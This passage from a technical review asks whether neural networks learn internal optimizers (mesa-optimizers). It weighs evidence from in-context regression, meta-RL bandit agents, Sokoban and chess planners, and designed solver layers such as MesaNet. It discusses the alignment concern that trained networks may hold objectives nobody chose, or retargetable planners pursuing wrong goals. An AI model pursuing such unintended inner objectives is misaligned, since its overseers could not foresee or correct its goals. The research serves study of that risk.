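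Dherin and colleagues state that the model never carries out this weight change. They also describe how the weights would change as examples enter the prompt one at a time, and write this sequence of changes as gradient descent. But they acknowledge that this form follows from algebra, because any sequence of weights can be written the same way if the loss may change at every step. For example, a weight W that goes from 2 to 7 to −1 follows gradient descent with a step size of 1 if the loss is first −5W and then 8W, although neither loss measures how well the model does at anything.

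Their experiments go beyond the algebra, but they used transformers trained on linear regression, not language models. In one experiment, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning on the same examples, and the two reduced the error in similar ways. An untrained control like the one Deutch and colleagues used would help show how much of this agreement comes from training. In a one-layer network, a single weight change fitted to up to 100 queries also worked well on new queries. That is closer to ordinary learning, though one would expect it in a network already trained to fit linear rules.

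Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues extended the result to the designs of current open language models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025). They tested it on Google's Gemma 3 and on Falcon. With 32-bit arithmetic, Gemma with changed weights and no prompt produced exactly the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. They had to recompute the weight changes for every token, and they note that infinitely many other changes would have worked.

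One of their prompts asked for a Mars weather forecast from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. It contained no examples and no rule to infer, yet the equivalence held just as well. An equivalence that holds for every prompt can't be used to tell whether a model is fitting data or only following an instruction. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise warn that their result doesn't imply a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

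### Evidence that would identify a solver

Evidence for a mechanism inside a model has to rule out other explanations of the model's behavior. The evidence for induction heads does this, because researchers can identify the heads involved and say what each one contributes. To show that a language model contains a regression solver, researchers would need to find internal quantities that determine its prediction in the way the algorithm requires. On the prompt (1, 2), (2, 3), one such quantity is the sum of inputs times labels, which is 8. If a researcher found where the model represents this sum and changed it to 10, a least-squares solver without an intercept would change its slope from 1.6 to 2 and its prediction at an input of 3 from 4.8 to 6. A lookup or an interpolation rule would not be expected to respond this way.

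None of the studies above performed this test on a language model. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, January 2026), a survey of theory about language models, still described the models' internal mechanisms as elusive and in-context learning as hard to fit into a single theory. The direct comparisons with gradient descent covered models with at most 7 billion weights, mostly on classification tasks that a model may simply recognize. Vacareanu and colleagues tested larger models but examined only their outputs, and none of those models is newer than April 2024.

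Regression scores alone would reveal even less about today's frontier models, which can write out a calculation or run a program. A useful test would pose a regression problem with new coefficients and noisy data, require an immediate answer, and examine the model's activations. Outside researchers can access the activations of large open-weight models, but not those of the leading closed models. They would first have to check the architecture, since some commercial models now include solver-like layers by design.

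## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn or plan internally

A regression solver only predicts, and its predictions don't affect the data it receives next. Hubinger and colleagues were more concerned about agents that choose actions. In 2019 they identified two sets of experiments with such agents as the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. Both relied largely on a simple gambling problem.

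### Learning while the weights are frozen

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, or arms, without knowing in advance how well each one pays. Every pull earns a reward and reveals something about that arm. The player has to test the arms long enough to avoid missing a better one, without wasting too many pulls on bad ones.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained recurrent networks on thousands of such problems. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step, these networks also received their previous action and the reward it earned. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward. The payouts changed and the hidden state reset with each new problem.

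Both groups then tested the agents on new problems without further training. In one test by Wang and colleagues, each of two arms gave a reward of 1 with its own hidden probability and 0 otherwise. Over 100 pulls, the agents lost less reward to bad choices than two standard algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, an optimal method for this problem. When the researchers withheld the reward input, the agents did no better than chance. Since the weights were frozen, whatever the agents learned about the arms must have been in the hidden state.

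The agents Duan and colleagues trained did about as well as the best hand-designed algorithms on most of their bandit problems. On the hardest, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agents' average total reward was 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index and 249.6 for random choice. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. This kind of network could therefore implement a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

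Another task shows what learning within an episode looks like. Wang and colleagues gave an agent 11 arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. Arm 11 always paid a tenth of the target's number, and the target changed at random between episodes. If the target is arm 2, the trained agent plays as follows:

| Pull | Arm | Reward | Total so far |
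|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 20.2 |

The first pull earns less than a random choice among the first ten arms, which would pay 1.4 on average, but it reveals which arm is the target. The agent's strategy averages 20.55 per episode, while a player who ignored arm 11 and tried the others one by one until finding the target would average 11.

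### The dispute over what this proves

In 2020, Adam Scholl wrote a widely read forum post about this line of research. Matthew Botvinick, one of Wang's co-authors, had said in an interview that a second learning algorithm emerged in the networks without anyone designing it. Scholl considered this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization, and tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it.

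Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result was predictable from basic reinforcement-learning theory. The best policy for a bandit problem bases each choice on the rewards so far, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so one should expect a trained agent to do the same. Shah compared this to a network that plays Pong and has to use the ball's position. He didn't object to calling the agent's policy a learning algorithm. But he thought the experiments provided almost no evidence about whether training puts a search algorithm into a network's weights, because they examined only behavior.

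The 11-armed task supports his view. An agent can play it perfectly without comparing any options, using one rule for the first pull and ten for the rest: after a reward of 0.1 choose arm 1, after 0.2 choose arm 2, and so on.

The ordinary two-armed problem requires more. If every payout probability is equally likely beforehand, an arm that has paid w times in n pulls has an expected payout of (w + 1)/(n + 2), so three wins in four pulls give 4/6. A good player has to keep these counts for each arm and consider how many pulls remain. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that an agent trained to the optimum would mimic the best possible policy and do all its learning in its hidden state. One participant in the 2020 discussion argued that trained agents do track such summaries and don't just repeat whatever paid last. If so, they estimate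 payouts much as a regression network estimates a slope. That would be a good reason to count them as weak mesa-optimizers, but estimating a payout doesn't require searching through plans.

Scholl replied that some of the agents' behavior suggested planning. In a task that neuroscientists use to detect planning, action A leads to room 1 three quarters of the time and to room 2 otherwise, while action B has the opposite odds. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose a player chooses A, lands in room 2 and receives a reward. A player that only repeats rewarded actions will choose A again, but one that plans will switch to B because B leads to room 2 more often. The agent's choices followed the planner's pattern, although the algorithm that trained it did no planning.

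Wang and colleagues warned that this pattern has other interpretations. The odds of reaching each room were the same in every episode, and only the better room changed, so a network could make the same choices without looking ahead by storing two rules: choose A when room 1 seems better, and B when room 2 does. Scholl also found it hard to imagine how Duan and colleagues' maze agents could find targets quickly without something like search. But an agent can search a maze by walking through it, and that is little evidence of whether it considers alternative routes before it moves.

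Hubinger agreed that the experiments were not really evidence about the inside of the network, but gave a reason to expect learning within an episode. A training algorithm can respond to an action only after the agent has taken it, so if acting well requires learning something first, the model has to do that learning itself. In the 11-armed task, a weight update at the end of the episode would come too late to help with the second pull. It could even be harmful, because the target will probably be a different arm in the next episode.

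Another researcher objected that a training algorithm could update the weights after every pull, and so do whatever the hidden state does. This is possible in principle, but each update would have to be large enough for one reward to change the next choice, and training changes these agents far more slowly. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method of Duan and colleagues as combining slow learning in the weights, which change only once every several episodes, with fast adaptation in the hidden state.

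Hubinger's argument implies that agents will learn within an episode whenever training on such tasks succeeds, but training did not reliably succeed. In a harder experiment, Wang and colleagues showed an agent two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always earned a reward. An agent that has mastered this task needs only one trial to know which picture to choose for the rest of the episode. With the best training settings, 43% of random seeds produced agents that reached this level, and only 26% did with a simpler network.

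### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one rests on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner may make the level unsolvable. Sokoban is therefore a better test of planning than a bandit problem, where a bad choice loses little reward and leaves every option available.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 900,000 randomly generated Sokoban levels. The agents had no model of the game's rules and no built-in procedure for trying out moves. The main network's memory was laid out like the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square. The network ran three layers three times before every move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, while three networks with built-in structure for planning solved between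 56% and 84%.

The network also solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty when Guez and colleagues made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which allowed more computation before its first move. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory solved only 74% of the ordinary levels, and waiting didn't improve its results. The researchers defined planning by behavior, so they did not try to establish what the network with that memory was computing while it waited.

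In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design. They trained linear probes to predict, from the network's memory of each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square. These probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the memory. Over a whole board, the memory probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate while the agent waited.

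A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the agent's memory. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and added the direction that began the long route to one square. They left the agent to complete the rest of the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

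| How often the agent solved the level by the longer route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, with probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Walking, with random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Pushing a box, with probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Pushing a box, with random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than the bandit agents' behavior, because altering the supposed plan changed the agent's actions in the predicted way. The order in which abilities appeared during training is also consistent with planning. Bush and colleagues examined the network every million steps for the first 50 million, and extra thinking time reliably improved its performance only once the probes could decode its plans well.

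### A stored plan and a search for one

An agent can have a plan without having compared it with any others. A driver who knows the way to work has a plan but doesn't need to search for it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction explicitly in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They counted a process as search only if it generated several full or partial plans, evaluated their outcomes and selected the best.

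The researchers found good evidence that the agent had a plan. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and changing the network's memory changed where the boxes went. The agent also sometimes walked in circles, and its plan changed 60% faster during these loops, as though it were using harmless moves to gain time. But the researchers found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan. The benefit of waiting was also unrelated to how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine in a level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not perform search.

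Some of their results, however, suggest that something in the network distinguishes good routes from bad ones. Changing the memory rarely made the agent push a box into an obvious dead end, and when the researchers stopped enforcing a bad plan, the agent usually formed a better one.

A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found a mechanism that could do this. Certain numbers in each square's memory represent pushing a box in a particular direction from that square. The network first activates a few of these near the boxes and targets. Its weights then extend each partial route square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes conflict, they suppress each other until only the stronger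 remains.

For example, suppose one route needs four pushes and another needs eight, and each round of computation adds one square to both ends of a route. The short route is complete after two rounds and the long one after four. By then, the short route may already have suppressed the long one. The network can therefore select short routes without calculating their length.

The researchers tested this account by changing the network. Erasing what the 59 route-related channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. When they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 level. This is impressive support for the account, since few wrong accounts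 would have led the researchers to this change.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. This seems fair if "agentic" is meant modestly. The network generates partial routes, removes those that fail and selects among the rest. This comes close to the earlier definition of search, although the network has only activation strengths instead of the explicit scores a textbook algorithm would use. It is more than a weak mesa-optimizer because it chooses pushes by their predicted effects, though only on a small board. Its objective also differs slightly from the one used in training. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the strength of a route does not reflect its length. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this difference benign, and it does no harm as long as short routes connect first.

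They analyzed one network in detail and found the same main components in four others trained from different seeds. That is encouraging, but five networks are too few to show that training reliably produces these components. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

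### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search through possible moves, but the network can also choose a move on its own, in a single forward pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network by itself, in positions where it found one clearly best line of play.

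A simple probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. Replacing the activations on a single square with those from an altered position had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move for certain squares that mattered only for later moves in the line. Some attention heads carried information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones, which helps explain how a future move can influence the present choice.

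These results make it unlikely that the network relies only on the current position. But following one good line for a few moves is a more limited ability than comparing several lines, and Bush and colleagues point out that the chess study did not investigate whether the network can plan more generally. Leela's training also favored looking ahead. Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, whose network learns to imitate the results of a tree search, so looking ahead is an obvious way to reduce its loss.

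### When training does not find search

Training has also failed to produce search in simpler settings. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained small transformers to find a path from a start to a goal in a graph, given as a list of connections between points. With a carefully chosen mix of training problems, the networks learned to compute which points could be reached from each point, working on all points in parallel. Each layer extended these sets, so the number of points searched could grow exponentially with depth. But this method became harder to learn as the graphs became larger, and neither adding weights nor letting the networks write out intermediate steps solved the problem.

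This resembles the earlier finding that training did not produce weights that perform correct logical inference, even though such weights exist. It counts against the idea that training produces search wherever search would help. However, the transformers were small, and their success on smaller graphs shows that the training data mattered as well as the architecture.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov gave a general reason to expect such failures. He used "search" to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best. Hubinger and colleagues had argued in 2019 that training favors simple models and that a searcher is a compact way to encode a complicated policy. Vendrov objected that short programs can be extremely slow. A program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order is only a few lines long but could run for years.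 A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, so any computation it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for producing a better direct response. The toy model from 2019 leaves this out, since it includes the effort of finding a searcher but not the computation needed to run one.

The Sokoban experiments give an idea of how much computation this takes. On the hardest levels, a larger network trained by Guez and colleagues solved 80% in under 48 minutes of computing time. A hand-written tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% but took ten hours. A network that must choose each move in a few rounds of computation cannot run a search nearly that extensive.

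Vendrov allowed an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where no shortcut does much better than search. Sokoban's random levels arguably fit this exception, so the planner found there doesn't refute him. He also accepted that training might favor controllers, which steer toward a target without comparing candidates.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputed the definition in the comments. He defined search as taking in any of a broad class of objectives and returning a solution that does well on it. In his view, listing candidates is only the crudest way to do this. He also counted gradient descent, and a person who solves a hard problem mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies. Vendrov replied that such a person considers perhaps a few dozen possibilities and is therefore "not very search-like". He said the same of a network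 that takes five steps of gradient descent before it answers, which would exclude most of the regression solvers.

The Sokoban agent is a borderline case under Vendrov's definition because it develops several partial routes, far fewer than the thousands of candidates in a conventional search. Wentworth's definition is closer to requiring that an optimizer be retargetable. It matters more for concerns about misaligned goals, because a procedure that can serve many objectives will still work well when it has the wrong one. The experiments above do not show that the agent meets this definition, since they changed its route but not its goal of putting boxes on targets. Taufeeque and colleagues identified channels that mainly mark where the targets are. If a researcher edited those channels to mark an empty square, and the agent then planned a route and delivered a box there, its planner would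 be retargetable at least in where it sends the boxes.

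## Attention layers with a least-squares solver built in

Engineers can build a least-squares solver into a network's architecture instead of relying on training to produce one. In 2023 work on next-item prediction, von Oswald and colleagues designed the mesa-layer, an attention layer that solves a ridge regression problem exactly at every token. In their construction, ordinary linear attention would need infinitely many layers to do the same. Language models with mesa-layers now exist, and several released models use a related layer that needs less computation. The solver in these networks comes from the design, but it is less clear what training does with it.

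### One exact solution per token

Like any attention layer, the mesa-layer gives each token a key k, a value v and a query q. It treats the keys so far as inputs and the values as their labels, and finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ).

Training sets the number λ, and a larger λ means a lighter penalty. The layer's output is Φq, the fitted model's prediction for the query. The solution is the usual ridge formula,

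Φ = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹.

Linear attention already computes the first factor. The inverse is new, and computing it from scratch at every token would be expensive. But each token adds only one key to the sum, so the layer can update the previous inverse, R, instead:

R ← R − (R k kᵀ R)/(1 + kᵀRk), starting from R = λI.

The denominator is a single number, so the layer never has to invert a matrix. Statisticians call this method recursive least squares.

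In the two-point prompt, the keys are 1 and 2 and the values are 2 and 3. With λ = 1, R starts at 1. The first key lowers it to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and the sum of values times keys is 2, so the slope is 1. The second key lowers R to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and raises the sum to 8. The slope is now 8/6, the ridge solution from the start of this reference. With λ = 100, the final slope would be 1.597, close to the least-squares slope of 1.6.

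The same update can be written as a correction to the slope. After the first example, the slope of 1 predicts 2 for an input of 2, but the label is 3, so the error is 1. The layer multiplies this error by the key (2) and the new R (1/6), then adds the result (1/3) to the slope.

### DeltaNet takes one gradient step instead

DeltaNet, which Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proposed in 2021, makes the same kind of correction with a step size β in place of R:

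Φ ← Φ + β(v − Φk)kᵀ.

This is one gradient step on the squared error of the latest pair alone. Here are both rules on the two-point prompt:

| After the example | R | Mesa-layer slope, λ = 1 | DeltaNet slope, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (2, 3) | 1/6 | 1.33 | 0.72 |

Like other methods that take gradient steps one example at a time, DeltaNet gives a result that depends on the order of the examples, while the mesa-layer reaches 8/6 in either order. In practice, DeltaNet computes β from the current token, so its step size can vary within a prompt. But unlike R, β doesn't take the earlier keys into account.

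This matters most when keys overlap. Suppose the layer should return 1 for the key (1, 0) and 0 for the key (0.6, 0.8). With β = 1, DeltaNet fits the first pair exactly, then changes Φ from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48) to fit the second. The first key now returns 0.64. A mesa-layer with a negligible penalty finds (1, −0.75), which fits both pairs. DeltaNet would have to see the pairs again several times to get close to that solution.

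DeltaNet needs much less compute, though, and has been more widely adopted. Gated DeltaNet adds a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old Φ before each step. Alibaba used this layer in three of every four blocks of Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, and kept the design for Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, uses a refined version of the rule in the same proportion of its blocks. The remaining blocks in these models use full attention, which keeps every earlier token available.

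### Two layers against seven

Von Oswald and his co-authors first used the mesa-layer to test their account of ordinary transformers. They reasoned that if a standard transformer approximates a least-squares solver over many layers, an exact solver should improve its predictions. They trained a two-layer network, with softmax attention followed by a mesa-layer, and compared it with standard seven-layer transformers. The sequences came from linear systems, linear systems with partly hidden states, and nonlinear systems.

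The two-layer network had the lowest error on these tasks, despite having far fewer weights than the seven-layer transformers. As standard transformers got deeper, their error approached the two-layer network's, much as an iterative solver approaches the exact solution when it takes more steps. Von Oswald and colleagues took both results as further evidence that standard transformers work as their theory describes.

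I would expect both results under many other theories too.

Ridge regression is close to the best possible method for the linear sequences, because they come from random linear rules. Any network that predicts them well must therefore come close to the two-layer network's error, whatever it computes inside. An exact solver would beat standard transformers even if they relied on an elaborate form of lookup, and better lookups would still narrow the gap. The test offers the theory some support because it could have failed, for example if training had been unable to use the new layer. But it is much weaker evidence than the probes of standard transformers or their telltale mistakes on regression prompts.

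Gradient descent learned to set up the regression problem in this experiment, although it didn't have to learn to solve it. Nobody specified which items the two-layer network should pair, yet its first layer learned the same copying step as in standard transformers. Networks made only of mesa-layers generally did worse, probably because softmax attention is better at copying one particular item.

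### From recursive least squares to MesaNet

The original mesa-layer was impractical for language models. Each R depends on the one before, so the layer must process tokens in order, and graphics chips are fast only when they process many tokens at once. Training was already ten times slower at about 400 million weights.

Forgetting caused another problem. A forget gate of 0.5 halves the sum of keys at each token and therefore doubles R. After ten tokens whose keys don't touch a given direction, R is 1,024 times larger in that direction, and the calculation becomes unstable. Without forget gates, perplexity was about 23% worse. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.)

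Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, solved both problems by dropping the recursion. Their layer keeps two running sums, G for values times keys and H for keys times keys, and both can fade safely. For each query, it solves

(H + Λ)x = q

and outputs Gx, where Λ is the penalty. In the two-point prompt with a penalty of 1, the layer turns the query 3 into 3/6 = 0.5 and multiplies it by 8 to predict 4. The 2023 construction for standard transformers changed the query in the same way.

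The layer finds x with the conjugate gradient method, which calculates the size of each step from the current problem and chooses directions that don't undo earlier progress. In the example, it takes a single step of size 1/6, whereas linear attention would use a stored step size. The part of each step that takes the most computation has the same form as linear attention, so existing software can run it on many tokens in parallel.

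The researchers trained models with roughly 140 million, 440 million and 940 million weights on up to 50 billion tokens of text. For a fair comparison, every model had the same overall design and saw the same data in the same order, and each had its own tuned learning rate. These are results for the largest size:

| Model | Perplexity on government reports | Recall of facts in the prompt | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
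|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 9.99 | 39.6% | 7.3% |
| DeltaNet | 10.02 | 40.5% | 7.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 9.88 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| MesaNet | 9.80 | 41.8% | 10.1% |
| Standard transformer | 9.69 | 52.3% | 7.0% |

A mesa-layer that takes no solver steps is a gated linear attention layer, so gated linear attention is the most useful comparison. Adding the solver lowered perplexity by about 2% and improved recall by about two percentage points. These gains are small for a layer that solves a least-squares problem exactly at every token. Fitting linear models to the prompt seems to help much less with text than with sequences that follow a linear rule.

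MesaNet is much worse at recall than a standard transformer because its memory is limited. The transformer keeps every earlier token, whereas each MesaNet head compresses them into matrices of fixed size. With keys of length 128, a head can store at most 128 unrelated key-value pairs without error, and the training sequences had 2,048 tokens. MesaNet predicted better than the transformer early in a text, until some point after the 512th token, and then fell behind.

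With the usual 30 solver steps, the layer also does roughly 30 times as much arithmetic as linear attention, although moving data often limits the speed of text generation more than arithmetic does. Stopping the solver once the remaining error was small enough reduced the average to about nine steps with no loss in performance. Long runs of identical tokens, such as the blank spaces in computer code, made the equations hard to solve. To keep the layer stable, von Oswald and colleagues limited how slowly it could forget and kept every entry of Λ above 0.25.

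Other designs change the solver or the problem. *Gated KalmaNet*, from Amazon, also performs ridge regression as the model runs and gives recent tokens more weight, but it uses Chebyshev iteration instead of conjugate gradients. Longhorn exactly minimizes a narrower objective, the error on the latest pair plus a penalty for moving away from the previous solution. Atlas fits only a window of recent tokens, and can use a small neural network instead of a linear model.

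### Layers that work with the optimizer reversed

Even when engineers build an optimizer into a layer, the network may not benefit from it as an optimizer. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) studied two designs, LaCT and ViTTT, whose layers update a small model by gradient descent as they read the input. They retrained these networks from scratch with the sign of every inner update reversed, so that each step made the fit worse.

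Performance barely changed. LaCT's perplexity on text went from 16.43 to 16.19, and ViTTT's image classification accuracy went from 79.3% to 79.6%. Liu and colleagues concluded that such layers don't work by memorizing pairs of keys and values, and showed algebraically that the layers are an elaborate form of linear attention.

This is a serious problem for descriptions of LaCT and ViTTT as optimizers, but it doesn't apply to the mesa-layer or DeltaNet. Both tested designs use an inner loss of −v·f(k), where f is the small model. Reversing the update is therefore equivalent to flipping the sign of every value, which training can easily compensate for. With a linear model and a step size of 0.1, the two-point prompt gives slopes of 0.2 and then 0.8, and the reversed rule gives −0.2 and then −0.8.

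Squared error behaves differently, because each correction depends on the current prediction. DeltaNet's slopes are 0.2 and 0.72, but the reversed rule gives −0.2 and −0.88. Each further reversed step would increase the error, and changing the sign of the values would not prevent this. The mesa-layer can't be reversed, because squared error has a minimum but no maximum.

Liu and colleagues also found that extra inner steps in a finished model improved the inner fit but made its predictions worse. They attribute this to a mismatch with training, where the model had learned to work with fewer steps. MesaNet's predictions got worse when it took far fewer steps than in training, but a mismatch could also explain that, so the result alone doesn't establish that the model needs accurate solutions. The comparison with gated linear attention is better evidence, because each model trained with its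 own rule.

### A designed optimizer with a learned objective

The mesa-layer is named after mesa-optimization, but it isn't a mesa-optimizer under either the 2019 definition or the weak one, because engineers wrote its solver. A mesa-layer with random weights would solve its regression problem as exactly as a trained one.

Training determines which problem the solver fits by setting the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, the layer predicts the next item if the keys are earlier items and the values are the items that followed them. If someone swapped the keys and values, the same solver would fit the examples (2, 1) and (3, 2), find a slope of 8/13, and estimate that the item before 3 was about 1.85. The solver can therefore be retargeted in a way that the learned regression solvers cannot, though only to other least-squares problems.

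Von Oswald and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2025 paper, saying that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers. Some chess engines similarly combine a hand-written search with a learned evaluation of positions. Part of the 2019 concern remains, since Hubinger and his co-authors worried about objectives that nobody chose. In a language model, researchers know that each mesa-layer minimizes squared error, but they don't know in advance what its keys and values will represent. The objective is still narrow, because it concerns only how well one set of vectors predicts another.

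Training partly determines how much a network relies on its solver, and it can also leave the solver mostly unused. If the penalty is very large, the layer divides every query by nearly the same number and behaves like linear attention. For the two-point prompt, a penalty of 50 gives a slope of 8/55, or about 0.145, while dividing 8 by 50 gives 0.16.

In MesaNet, the number of solver steps needed varied between heads. In almost every layer, one or two heads had equations that became harder to solve as the text grew longer, and these heads often forgot very little. The other heads' equations stayed easy, so a few steps were enough. The largest model has 12 heads per layer, which suggests that gradient descent produced only a small minority of heads that benefit from long, accurate solutions. The researchers' limits on forgetting and on the penalty may have influenced this pattern.

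None of this establishes that gradient descent would build a solver on its own. Adding one could produce the same gain whether or not a standard transformer already runs a slow approximation of it. A more informative experiment would train a single mesa-layer to reproduce everything a standard transformer does after its first layer, then compare the two on sequences unlike those in training. If they made the same unusual mistakes, that would be much better evidence that the transformer had learned to solve the same least-squares problem.
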